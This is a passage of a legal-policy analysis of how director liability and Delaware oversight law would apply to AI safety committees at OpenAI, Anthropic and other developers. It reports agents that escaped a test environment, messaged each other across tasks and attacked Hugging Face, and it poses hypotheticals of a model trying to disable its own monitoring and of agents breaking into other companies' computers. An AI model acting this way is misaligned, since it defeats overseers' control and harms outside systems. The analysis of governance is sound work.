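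Attendance is a crude measure, since a director can sit through every meeting without asking a question, but it describes what directors do rather than how the company performs. The Cato Institute's *What Are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy* also reports that investors reacted worse to the companies' acquisitions and that research spending produced less revenue.

The main difficulty with this study is that the law both reduced directors' exposure to lawsuits and freed boards from having to put shareholders first. The second change alone might lead boards to make acquisitions that are worse for shareholders. The study also followed the companies for only two years, to exclude the pandemic. Nevada has since gone further, and Barzuza (2026), in *Nevada v. Delaware*, argues that its law now effectively blocks shareholder litigation.

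### Laws against derivative suits

Derivative suits provide a closer test of the liability that independent directors face for poor oversight. Between 1989 and 2005, twenty-three American states adopted universal demand laws, which require every shareholder to ask the board to sue before starting a derivative suit. In Delaware, shareholders can still skip this step by arguing that the board is biased. Because the states acted in different years, researchers can compare companies already covered by such a law with those not yet covered.

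After these laws took effect, companies adopted more provisions protecting their managers from shareholders, according to Ian Appel's *Governance by Litigation*. Companies also spent more on research and produced more patents, according to Lin, Liu and Manso's *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation*. The threat of derivative suits therefore seems to keep managers more answerable to shareholders but also to discourage some useful risks.

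Neither result isolates independent directors or measures how well a board watches for lawbreaking. The laws also did not restrict securities class actions, so shareholders who could no longer bring a derivative suit could sometimes bring a class action instead.

### Who agrees to serve

A change in liability can improve or damage a board without changing how any director behaves, because it affects who accepts the job. Masulis, Shen and Zou (2024) studied this effect in *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors*. They used a 1999 federal appeals court ruling, in a case about Silicon Graphics, that made securities class actions much harder to bring in California and other western states.

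The study scored newly recruited directors on ten characteristics, including executive experience, qualifications and industry knowledge, for three years before and after the ruling. Scores for recruits to companies based in the affected states improved relative to those for recruits elsewhere. The improvement came entirely from recruits who were not already directors or senior executives at a public company. The ruling had no clear effect on the quality of recruits who already held such a job.

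It also did little to keep good directors from leaving. This makes sense because people already on a board have accepted the risk and know the company, while outsiders know mainly that directors get sued. The effect was strongest where lawsuits were more likely or good local candidates were scarce.

The study measures who joined boards, not how they performed, and a former executive with an advanced degree may still prepare poorly for meetings. It also defines liability as the risk of being sued, regardless of who pays, so its results suggest that the risk of a lawsuit can deter candidates even if they expect to lose no money.

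India's Companies Act of 2013 made an independent director liable for a company's offences if the director knew of them and consented, or had failed to act diligently. Naaraayanan and Nielsen, in *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*, found that more independent directors then left their boards, particularly at companies facing more legal and regulatory risk. The Act also limited independent directors' terms and stopped them from receiving stock options, which gave some of them other reasons to leave.

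The departures are worrying because the riskiest companies need good directors most. In a 2014 survey by the American Association of Bank Directors, quoted by Masulis and colleagues, about a quarter of responding banks also said that at least once in five years they had lost a director or candidate, or had someone refuse to serve on the loan committee, because of fear of personal liability. The association represents people who would like less liability, and banks with complaints may have been the most likely to respond.

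Together, the legal studies provide better evidence that liability changes who serves as an independent director than that it makes directors more vigilant. Company filings list a new director's qualifications, but researchers can't see whether the director asked harder questions.

### The defence of near-zero payments

In a 2006 policy analysis, Black and colleagues defend a system in which outside directors almost never pay personally for oversight failures, though they do not extend this defense to dishonest directors. They argue that directors have other reasons to do the job well: their reputation, their standing among colleagues, any shares they own, and a wish to avoid years of litigation. If these reasons are strong enough, a greater threat of liability would make directors only slightly more careful and would have several drawbacks.

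The threat of liability can make directors too cautious. A director who owns few shares gains little when a risky project succeeds. If that director could lose a house when it fails, voting against the project is sensible, even if shareholders would want the risk. Boards might also spend their time building a record to show a judge. Wealthy, experienced people would be the first to decline board seats, since they have the most to lose and are the most lucrative to sue.

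A company could try to compensate such people with higher fees. Black and colleagues argue that this would create a new problem, because a director who depends on the fee will be reluctant to challenge the chief executive or resign in protest.

Achim Wambach, in a comment on the paper by Black and colleagues, argued that the absence of payments by directors might show that the law works, because an effective threat rarely has to be carried out. Black and colleagues reply that directors are likely to pay in a securities case only if the company has misled investors when selling shares, become insolvent and bought too little insurance, and at least one director is rich enough to be worth pursuing. This would be an odd way to design a deterrent, because whether directors pay depends partly on how much insurance the company bought.

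Wambach also doubted that companies would have to pay directors more, citing a Canadian study by Core that found no meaningful link between directors' cash pay and their insurance cover. The reply was that Canadian directors already faced almost no risk, so the study could not show whether pay would rise if the risk became serious. The departures in India support this reply, although they concern resignations rather than fees.

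Christian Schmies, the other commentator, thought directors' caution mattered less on a German supervisory board, whose members do not set business policy. Black and colleagues answer that anyone with real influence over a company can still make it too timid. Their reply has less force for oversight of legal compliance. A director who is too strict about food safety may cost shareholders money, but directors should not take bold risks with listeria in the first place.

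The defence is weakest where it depends on reputation. Black and colleagues concede that the law alone does not give directors enough reason to be vigilant, so most of the incentive has to come from other pressures. The studies of restatements support them on accounting. But the market does not distinguish well between directors on the same board, and American directors lost some pay because of environmental fines, but not votes or seats. A defender could reply that the pay cuts and lower emissions are evidence of another informal pressure, and that nobody has shown that making directors pay out of their own pockets would work better.

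### Rewards for vigilance

Assaf Hamdani and Reinier Kraakman accept that higher liability would have drawbacks, but think directors need a stronger incentive than reputation. In *Rewarding Outside Directors*, they propose paying directors for exceptional vigilance. The risk of losing a $200,000 bonus gives a director the same reason to investigate as the risk of a $200,000 fine, but the bonus doesn't deter good candidates.

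Giving directors shares would be simpler than creating a separate reward for exposing misconduct, and Black and colleagues suggest that larger shareholdings might improve directors' incentives more than greater liability would. But shares can give directors a reason to keep misconduct hidden. A director who exposes false accounts or an unsafe product will usually see the share price fall, while one who says nothing can sell before anyone else finds out. Hamdani and Kraakman therefore argue that the separate reward is necessary.

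Someone has to decide which directors have earned a reward for good oversight, which is difficult because good oversight often has no visible result. If a board insists on proper testing and no contamination occurs, the person deciding can't easily tell whether the directors were diligent or lucky. Rewarding only the discovery of misconduct would be easier, but it would give directors nothing for preventing misconduct and could encourage them to let a problem grow until discovering it would earn a reward.

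Supporters can answer that courts already face the same uncertainty when they decide whether directors were at fault. Wrongly refusing to pay a bonus also does much less damage than wrongly entering a judgment for $100 million. Even so, the proposal works best when a director receives a warning and must choose between investigating it and keeping quiet, as Vasant Raval had to at InfoGroup. It helps less when a board has no reporting system and no warning arrives.

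### Putting directors' pay at risk

In *Taking Compliance Seriously*, John Armour, Jeffrey Gordon and Geeyoung Min argue that paying managers in shares leads them to spend too little on obeying the law. A compliance programme reduces profits now, while the fine it might have prevented could come years later, after the managers have sold their shares. Many companies also pay their directors in shares, which gives the people supervising the managers the same bias. Armour, Gordon and Min favour making directors lose some of that pay after a serious compliance failure.

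Such a penalty would be small compared with the company's loss, but it would cost a typical director far more than lawsuits do now. One year's pay, at the 2020 average, would be $342,030, and nobody would have to prove that the director was rich enough to be worth suing. The penalty's limit would also protect recruitment, because candidates would know in advance that they couldn't lose their homes.

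Lawmakers can tie a director's liability to pay, as Japan's did, though their aim was to reduce liability. Black and colleagues describe how, after a court ordered managers of Daiwa Bank to pay $775 million, a 2002 law let companies limit an outside director's liability to twice the director's annual pay. For liability capped this way to have any effect, the company or an official would have to claim the money, since a private lawyer has little reason to sue over so small a sum. The rules would also have to stop directors from insuring against the loss the way German executives insure their deductible.

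The proposal also conflicts with the idea that directors should be free to walk away. Black and colleagues wrote when fees were a minor part of most directors' income. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, board pay at listed companies has risen far above the $133,930 recorded in 2000, and directors with seats at several companies may earn about half a million dollars in total. A director with that much to lose might hide a problem instead of reporting it. The rule would therefore have to treat directors who report a failure promptly much better than those who wait for outsiders to find it.

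The fall in directors' pay after environmental fines suggests that cutting pay is a practical penalty, but it doesn't show that the threat of losing pay prevents failures. Those boards chose to cut their own pay after the fines. A director who expects the board to set a penalty that all its members will bear may reasonably expect it to be mild.

### Lawsuits that expose what directors did

Another view is that oversight suits can influence directors even if insurers pay every dollar, because the suits make information public. Hillary Sale wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2024 that these cases have revealed large gaps between what managers knew and what directors knew. A board that learns of ten positive listeria tests at Blue Bell can ask whether its own managers would have passed on such results.

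Suits can also change the company directly. In Erickson's study of derivative suits in the federal courts, few ended in a payment, while more ended with the company agreeing to change its governance. Boeing's first settlement brought in money and also committed the company to keeping directors with relevant expertise on its board.

Brochet and Srinivasan found that directors whom plaintiffs singled out don't lose more seats on other boards than their colleagues do, which suggests that public exposure isn't what hurts directors. Most suits also end before the public learns much. Settlements stop witnesses from testifying, and Meta's directors settled on the second day of their trial. Insurance makes settling easier because directors don't have to pay with their own money. Delaware also limits shareholders' access to emails, which leaves less for a suit to reveal.

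A suit can make useful information public even if it fails or never reaches trial. The pension funds that sued Boeing's directors lost, but the judge's opinion described how closely Boeing's safety committee had followed the company's problems and which problems had persisted anyway, and other boards could read it.

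## How present law would treat an AI safety committee

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about artificial intelligence as of May 2026. None appears to have done so by early December. Any forecast therefore has to apply cases about makers of ice cream and airplanes to companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. One of these companies, OpenAI, has a board committee that can stop a release, and public documents describe the committee's powers in some detail.

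### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024 as an advisory body with ninety days to make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) listed its chief executive, Sam Altman, among the first four members, so the committee was not independent of management. Altman left the committee in September 2024, when the board gave it its present authority. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who headed Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department when he joined OpenAI's board.

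The committee belongs to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the for-profit company that develops and sells the models. The for-profit, OpenAI Group, is a public benefit corporation, meaning that its board must consider other interests besides those of shareholders. OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, after negotiating conditions with two state attorneys general. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describe what the committee can do:

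- It oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, at the for-profit as well as the nonprofit.
- A contract gives it an effective right of approval over the for-profit's actions on safety and security.
- It can require precautions, and even halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.

The chair of OpenAI's safety committee can't be a director of the for-profit, but may attend all its board and committee meetings and must receive any safety information its directors get. On safety and security, the for-profit's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

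The committee has few duties to report to outsiders. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. Members of a separate committee on mission and strategy must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year. The memorandum doesn't require the safety committee to report its own decisions to anyone outside OpenAI.

According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. The campaign found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, so its part-time members probably depend on the company's employees for most of their information.

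Until September 2026, Kolter was also the only nonprofit director who did not sit on the for-profit's board. That month the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano is an AI safety researcher at the federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he will attend the for-profit's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

### The committee in the White House accord

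Other developers have promised to set up something similar. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord at the White House. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord's four layers of controls. The fourth is an "independent committee of the board of directors" that receives reports from the teams running the safety controls and from internal and external auditors, and must ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

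The clause gives the committee no express power to stop a release. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the accord is not legally binding and does not say what the committee must do if an auditor finds something serious. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* says the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise of this kind. Such a case would be against the company, so it would pose little direct risk to the committee's members.

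The accord could still matter in an oversight suit. If a company promised a committee and never created one, a shareholder could cite the broken promise as evidence that the board had made no effort. If the company did create one, auditors would send it their findings, so its members would find it harder to claim that nobody had warned them.

### Is model safety mission-critical?

AI safety is probably mission-critical at a company whose main product is a frontier model. As Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026) explains, food safety was mission-critical for Blue Bell because it was a food company with a single product. A developer that sells access to one family of models depends on the safety of those models in much the same way. OpenAI's directors would find it especially hard to call safety a side issue, because the for-profit's charter requires them to put safety ahead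 of shareholders' financial interests.

The answer is less certain at a company such as Google or Microsoft, where AI is one business among several. Courts have, however, treated a single important operation as mission-critical before. Microsoft's directors have another possible defence because the company is incorporated in Washington State, whose courts have not decided whether Caremark claims exist there. A Washington appeals court avoided the question in December 2025, when it dismissed a suit over Starbucks' labour practices on other grounds.

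Calling model safety mission-critical would mainly help a shareholder sue a board that has no system for overseeing safety, but the largest developers have promised to have one. The SolarWinds case also showed that, even when a risk is mission-critical, directors can win if they did not let the company break any positive law. A shareholder suing over an AI release would therefore want to identify a law that the company broke.

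### The laws an AI developer could break

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonized. An April 2026 article on Mondaq gives the starting date of New York's law.

| Law | In effect from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers |
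| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Broadly similar |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for the framework and audits | Broadly similar, plus a yearly independent audit |

According to BillTrack50, California developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that addresses risks including cyberattacks and loss of control over a model (see also Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The Illinois audit checks whether the developer complies with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

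California's law, the only one of the three in effect during 2026, requires a large developer to publish its own safety rules rather than simply forbidding it to release a dangerous model. The state can penalize the developer for breaking those rules, so the company writes part of the law that its directors might later be accused of knowingly violating. If the company promises to hold back any model that has escaped a test environment until engineers fix the cause, releasing it before then breaks the law. The same release may be lawful if the company promised only to consider such incidents.

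California can fine an AI company for breaking promises in the safety framework it publishes under state law, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend promising less. OpenAI has two safety frameworks. The older one, the Preparedness Framework, covers models that OpenAI uses only internally and says the company will stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. OpenAI published the second in May 2026 to comply with California's law and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it "watered-down" and says it mostly covers models released to outsiders. If that is right, OpenAI could break a promise in the older framework without breaking California law. OpenAI's lawyers might reply that no company would set itself ambitious goals if the state could fine it for missing them.

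Older laws apply too, including the federal law that makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. Prosecutors could easily apply it to an employee who told an AI agent (a system that carries out computer tasks by itself) to break into another company's computers. It is less clear whether the employee's company commits a crime if the agent does this against instructions.

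Congress could also change which laws can support an oversight claim. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that no federal statute overrides state AI laws, and that a leading House bill was being redrafted to preserve stronger state rules. If Congress replaced the state laws with weaker federal ones, oversight claims against AI companies' directors would become harder to bring, even though the models would be no safer.

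### Warnings that would count as red flags

In the 2026 Boeing decision, Justice Zurn held that a warning must create "a need to act so clear" that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*. A presentation on how AI models are getting better at hacking would be far too general to meet that standard. A memo would be a strong candidate if it reported that a particular model had broken into another company's computers, that nobody had fixed the cause, and that the model was due for release in a week.

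Such a warning counts against the committee's members only if it reaches the committee. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain pieces together the earlier signs from what OpenAI and its staff disclosed. In May, a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were messaging one another, but did not understand its significance. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

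OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the members about the earlier signs. If nobody did, they could not have ignored a red flag. The question would then be, as in the Blue Bell and Teligent cases, whether a protocol required staff to report such incidents to the board or whether managers were left to decide what to report.

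Outside assessors may make warnings less likely to stop with management. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. A written finding from one of them would be a better red flag than an engineer's worry in a chat message, if the assessors or the company send it to the committee.

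### Who could sue

Shareholders of an ordinary private company in Delaware can inspect records and bring derivative suits, as shareholders of a listed company can. But a private company has fewer shareholders, and most are founders, employees or investment funds. Employees may not want to sue their employer, and a fund that sues a company it has backed may find other founders reluctant to take its money. If the company goes bankrupt, a trustee or plan administrator can sue without these worries.

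The same kinds of plaintiffs can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation, and its public purpose adds very few others. Under the Delaware Code, the directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Those people can't sue over a failure to do so, but shareholders can if they together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

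A 2 percent stake in OpenAI Group would be worth about $16 billion. The nonprofit owns about a quarter of the stock, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, and Not For Private Gain values that stake at close to $200 billion, which implies a total of about $800 billion for the company. The threshold would fall to $2 million if OpenAI listed its shares on a stock exchange, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. An oversight claim about breaking the law probably doesn't have to meet either threshold, because it doesn't concern how the directors balanced competing interests.

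OpenAI's committee is further protected from shareholder suits because it belongs to the nonprofit, which has no shareholders. Shareholders of OpenAI Group could sue that company's directors, including any who also serve on the committee, but Kolter and Christiano are not directors of the company. A shareholder might argue that the two still owe OpenAI Group a duty because their committee can block its releases, or that the nonprofit owes one because it controls the company. The recent eXp decision would make the second argument harder. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Chancery Court Sends A Clear Message*, Chancellor McCormick rejected a claim that a group of controlling shareholders had an oversight duty merely because of their control.

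As nonprofit directors, Kolter and Christiano owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. Delaware's attorney general represents those beneficiaries, whom her office identifies as "all of humanity". She is the most likely person to sue the two directors, because the nonprofit could sue only if its board, made up of their colleagues, decided to. California's attorney general can also take disputes over the memorandum to a San Francisco court, but the memorandum is with the nonprofit, not the individual directors.

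The new AI laws don't let private citizens sue either, at least in Illinois. Lawmakers there amended the bill before it passed to make this clear. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that only the state's attorney general can seek the civil penalties, which can reach $3 million per violation.

### A hypothetical release

Suppose an ordinary Delaware corporation sells one frontier model. Its board has nine members, and a committee of three independent directors must approve each release. A week before a release, the head of safety tells the committee that agents running on the new model escaped a test environment and reached other companies' computers. Nobody has found the cause. The company's published framework, which California law requires it to follow, forbids releasing a model in this condition, and the directors know it. They approve the release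 anyway, and the minutes record the warning and the vote but no discussion.

Two months later, customers' agents do the same thing on a much larger scale. The company spends $350 million on settlements, fines and repairs, and a shareholder sues the three directors. Each row below changes only one fact.

| Changed fact | Probable result for the three directors |
|---|---|
| None | A judge could infer bad faith |
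| The head of safety described the escape as a minor network fault | No red flag, so that claim fails |
| Engineers had found the cause and were reporting progress on a fix | No bad faith, unless the directors knew the framework still forbade release |
| The framework did not cover escapes and no other law applied | Business risk, so the claim probably fails |
| Lawyers had advised that the framework did not apply to this release | Claim probably fails |
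| The minutes showed two hours of questions and strict conditions on the release | Bad faith is harder to infer, but a knowing breach of the framework could still be enough |
| Nobody wrote down the warning | The shareholder may never learn of it |

If the head of safety played down the escape, the directors would be in the same position as Teligent's, and the head of safety might be liable as an officer. The directors would still need a reporting system of their own.

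Working on a fix helped Boeing's directors, but the effort has to be genuine. In the eXp case, the board allegedly let insiders control the investigations and ignored the advice of outside lawyers. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* interprets the ruling as a warning that superficial responses to red flags may not be enough. A committee that asked for a fix but never checked on it would be in a weaker position than Boeing's directors and a stronger one than eXp's.

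Legal advice may be the most useful defence for directors of an AI company. Illumina's directors won partly because their decision was, in the judge's words quoted by A&O Shearman, "an exercise in business judgment in the face of uncertain regulatory risk". Courts have had little chance to interpret the new frontier AI laws, so a lawyer can often honestly say that the company's duty is unclear. The defence should weaken as courts settle what the laws mean. It would not help directors whose lawyers had told them that a release was illegal.

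The last row is the most troubling because if the head of safety gave the warning by phone and nobody recorded it in the minutes, a shareholder who can obtain only formal records might find nothing. The missing minutes could support a claim that the committee had no system for overseeing safety, but that claim is weak if the committee met regularly and kept minutes on other subjects.

Even with the original facts, the court would probably dismiss the shareholder's suit for lack of a demand on the board, unless the committee told the full board about the warning or two other directors had conflicts of their own. A shareholder can sue without a demand only if at least half of the directors, here five of nine, are unable to judge the claim fairly, and only three received the warning. The other six directors' ignorance of the warning would therefore protect the whole board from the suit, including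 the three who knew. A bankruptcy trustee would not face this obstacle.

### Harm to the company and harm to everyone else

Suppose the agents in the example cost hospitals, banks and other outsiders $5 billion. The derivative suit could recover only the company's loss of $350 million, or 7 percent of the outsiders' losses. If the victims couldn't trace the attacks to the model, they might recover nothing, and the company's loss could fall to a few million dollars, even though the directors' misconduct and the harm to outsiders would be the same.

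Shareholders can bring an oversight claim over harm to outsiders only if that harm costs the company money. OpenAI already faces lawsuits alleging that its products led to wrongful deaths and psychological manipulation, according to Business Standard. If OpenAI Group paid the plaintiffs, its shareholders could try to recover the money from directors, but would have to prove that the directors acted in bad faith. State fines would add little to the company's loss. A single Illinois penalty is at most $3 million, less than 1 percent of the $350 million in the example.

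In the eXp ruling, McCormick accepted that widespread sexual assault could be a "corporate trauma" serious enough to support an oversight claim. Directors can therefore face a claim over injuries to people as well as over false accounts or a failed product. But any damages still compensate the company, and the people who were assaulted have to bring their own cases.

The gap between the harm to outsiders and the losses of shareholders and directors would be widest in a catastrophe. Once the claims against a company are large enough to bankrupt it, further harm costs its shareholders nothing, and long before that point the damages exceed what a few directors could pay. A committee member would therefore face no greater personal loss from a disaster that cost outsiders $10 trillion than from one that cost them $1 trillion.

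OpenAI's nonprofit structure offers a partial way around this. An attorney general acting for the public could argue that a reckless release damaged the nonprofit's mission, whatever it cost OpenAI Group. That damage would be hard to price, however, and any money recovered would presumably go to the nonprofit rather than the victims. An attorney general would more likely ask a court to enforce the committee's powers or remove a director.

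### The committee's records as its defence

An active safety committee makes its members harder to sue. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases* quotes Zurn as observing in the Boeing case that the shareholders had themselves described "a board that was attentive to safety". She added that directors are not liable "merely because a generalized risk materialized".

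OpenAI's committee could probably present a similar record. It has an expert chair, and by his account it has delayed several models. If a model it approved caused a disaster, a plaintiff would struggle to show that its members had knowingly abandoned their duty. Reports from outside assessors could also help the members, since Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on carefully chosen experts. But the reports would weaken the defense of a member who read a clear recommendation to delay a model and voted to release it without asking what reason there was to reject the recommendation.

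This protection is reasonable for directors who question what they hear and sometimes refuse. But a committee could build a similar record just by meeting every month, requesting more data and delaying releases over minor points. Judges and the public would both have trouble telling the two kinds of committee apart. Kolter's testimony established that OpenAI's committee formally requested two delays, but not which dangers prompted them or what the company changed before releasing the models.

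## What liability would motivate members of an AI safety committee

A liability rule meant to make committee members think carefully about each release, and not just keep good records, has to specify what counts as a breach, who can act on it, what a member loses, and whether anyone else may pay on the member's behalf. A weak provision on any of these points can make the others ineffective.

### What the published proposals leave open

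*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes amending state corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup, modeled on the audit committee of a listed company. The committee would have three independent members, all experts in AI safety, drawn from universities, AI labs and other companies. They would recommend a compliance framework to the board and require periodic audits. But the proposal does not give the committee power to stop a release, and it does not address what happens to a member who neglects the job.

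Fan and Nguyen suggest that candidates could put their names on a list kept by the venture capital industry's trade association. That would help startups find experts. But people who want a seat would then depend on the goodwill of investors, who may not choose someone known for blocking releases.

Anthropic already has such a committee. Citing the company's October filing to sell shares to the public, The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the safety and risk committee has two members: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither has a background in AI research.

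The main proposals in Congress put duties on companies. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes talks about letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test a developer's products and demand proof that the developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not find out what "reasonable" would mean.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review the largest developers. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

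Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence. The penalty is for developing the technology, so it would not clearly apply to an independent director who oversees that work badly.

As publicly described, none of these proposals makes a committee member answer for poor oversight, so all four choices are still open.

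### What should count as a breach

Suppose the staff send the committee an 80-page evaluation of a new model the evening before a vote. On page 63, they report that the model tried to switch off its own monitoring in one of fifty tests. A member reads only the two-page summary, which leaves out this result, and votes to release the model.

If the law requires bad faith, as Delaware's does, a committee member who did not know about a problem is almost certainly safe from liability. This standard spares honest mistakes and makes the job easier to accept, but it also lets members protect themselves by not reading reports in full.

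A gross negligence standard might hold a committee member liable for approving a powerful model based on a two-page summary, since a court could ask whether any sensible person would do that. But nobody could tell her beforehand how much reading was enough. She would probably protect herself by getting a lawyer or consultant to certify that the committee's process was normal for the industry.

Following normal practice is not always a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which an American court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver aboard, although tugs commonly went without one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. Reading an evaluation is likewise a small burden compared with the harm a dangerous model could do. However, the tugboat case concerned ordinary carelessness, and it would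 be harder to call a committee member grossly negligent for doing what every other committee did.

The rule could instead require each member, before a vote, to read the full evaluation, question the person who ran it and record reasons for the decision. The member in the example plainly broke the first duty, and nobody would have to prove what she knew or guess what a reasonable person would have done. Members would also know in advance how to avoid liability. Mondaq's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* points out that rules on audit committees already give directors a baseline like this, while regulation of AI is fractured.

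A cynical member would escape liability by scrolling through the file and signing reasons that a lawyer had drafted. The rule could make this harder by requiring members to respond in their reasons to the evaluators' most serious finding and to state what evidence would have changed their vote, because a standard paragraph can't easily do either.

If the company writes the list of duties, it will have the same incentive to promise little that California's law gives it now. A regulator's list may go out of date. For example, duties written for chatbots could leave out the tests that matter most for agents that run for days without supervision.

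Failure to perform a listed duty seems the best main trigger for liability, because a part-time committee is most likely to fail through inattention, which a bad-faith rule does not cover. A bad-faith rule is still necessary for a member who performs every listed duty while hiding a danger from the others.

### Who should enforce the rule

Shareholders already have lawyers willing to work for a share of the winnings. Those lawyers need large claims, so they would ignore a breach that carried only a modest fine. They also can't sue until the company has lost money. Some shareholders may also want the release to go ahead. The company can avoid a judgment by settling with insurance money or keeping a director's knowledge out of the minutes.

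Injured outsiders have the best reason to care about the harm, but they would gain little from suing a committee member. If a model did $5 billion of damage and a member had $10 million, the victims would recover a fifth of a cent on the dollar from her, so they would do better to sue the company. The prospect of thousands of claimants would also deter good candidates, most of whom could not pay even one large judgment.

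A regulator can act before anyone is hurt, and it doesn't need the case to be profitable. It can read the minutes, check which members opened the evaluation, and fine a member even if the release turned out to be harmless.

The main risk is that the regulator does nothing. Regulators elsewhere have rarely punished non-executives, and political support in the United States is uncertain. Reuters reported that President Trump considers existing powers adequate, which suggests he would not sign a bill with new rules. Under Anthropic's draft, no federal agency except the Commerce Department could suspend a model. If Congress gave one agency the same exclusive power to bring cases against committee members, a company would have to win over only that agency.

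A legislature could reduce this risk by letting state attorneys general bring cases too. It could also let outside evaluators refer a suspected breach to the regulator, and require the regulator to publish its reasons if it took no action, so that inaction would at least be embarrassing.

### What the member should lose, and who may pay

| Sanction | Main advantage | How a member or company could escape it |
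|---|---|---|
| Capped fine | Candidates know the most they can lose | The company raises the member's pay to cover it |
| Forfeited pay | The company still holds the money | The company pays out early, or a friendly board finds no fault |
| Bar from office | No insurer can serve it | The member becomes an adviser or a board observer |
| Public censure | Cheap, and possible in minor cases | The statement is so vague that nobody can tell who did what |

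A fine or forfeiture based on pay needs a minimum amount, because some nonprofits pay their directors little or nothing. Members of a committee like OpenAI's, which belongs to a nonprofit, might otherwise owe nothing. A bar on serving as a director also needs to be worded to cover private developers, because the usual American order covers only public companies.

Censure could matter most to the academic researchers whom Fan and Nguyen want to recruit. A professor may never want another board seat but cares what colleagues think. Since other companies seldom distinguish between directors who served on the same board, the regulator would have to describe what each member did.

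A member who did nothing wrong should not lose a year's pay because a regulator made a mistake. This is the one good argument for insurance, but an appeal is a better solution because insurance protects careless members just as well as innocent ones.

The company should still pay for members' lawyers. A member who had to fund three years of litigation personally could be ruined financially even if they won, and few experts would accept that risk. A ban on reimbursement for the sanction itself has to cover private insurance policies and wealthy backers as well as the company and its insurer. An AI law could combine Britain's ban on selling insurance against such sanctions with the promise the SEC usually demands, to accept no reimbursement from anyone.

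A pay rise is harder to police. If a company adds $50,000 a year to members' fees to compensate them for the risk, the rule may still work, because a careful member keeps the extra money and a careless one may lose more than that. The rule fails only if the company raises a member's pay after that member is fined.

### A calculation using Anthropic's board pay

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's independent directors will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock awards. A committee chair gets another $30,000. The policy takes effect around the time of the share sale, and the stock awards start with the 2027 annual meeting.

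This pay is generous but not extraordinary. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 500 Director Compensation* (2025) reports average director pay of $336,352 at the largest listed American companies and $364,598 at those in information technology. *Director Compensation Is Up, But Not For Leadership Roles* (Vnuk, White and Jean-Louis, 2026) reports a median of $342,000 at the hundred largest.

Consider a member with Anthropic's pay who fails in her duties, after which a release goes badly wrong. The calculation assumes that:

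- she has $10 million that a creditor could take
- the company is still holding three years of her stock awards, worth $975,000
- she would otherwise have kept this seat, and no other, for five more years
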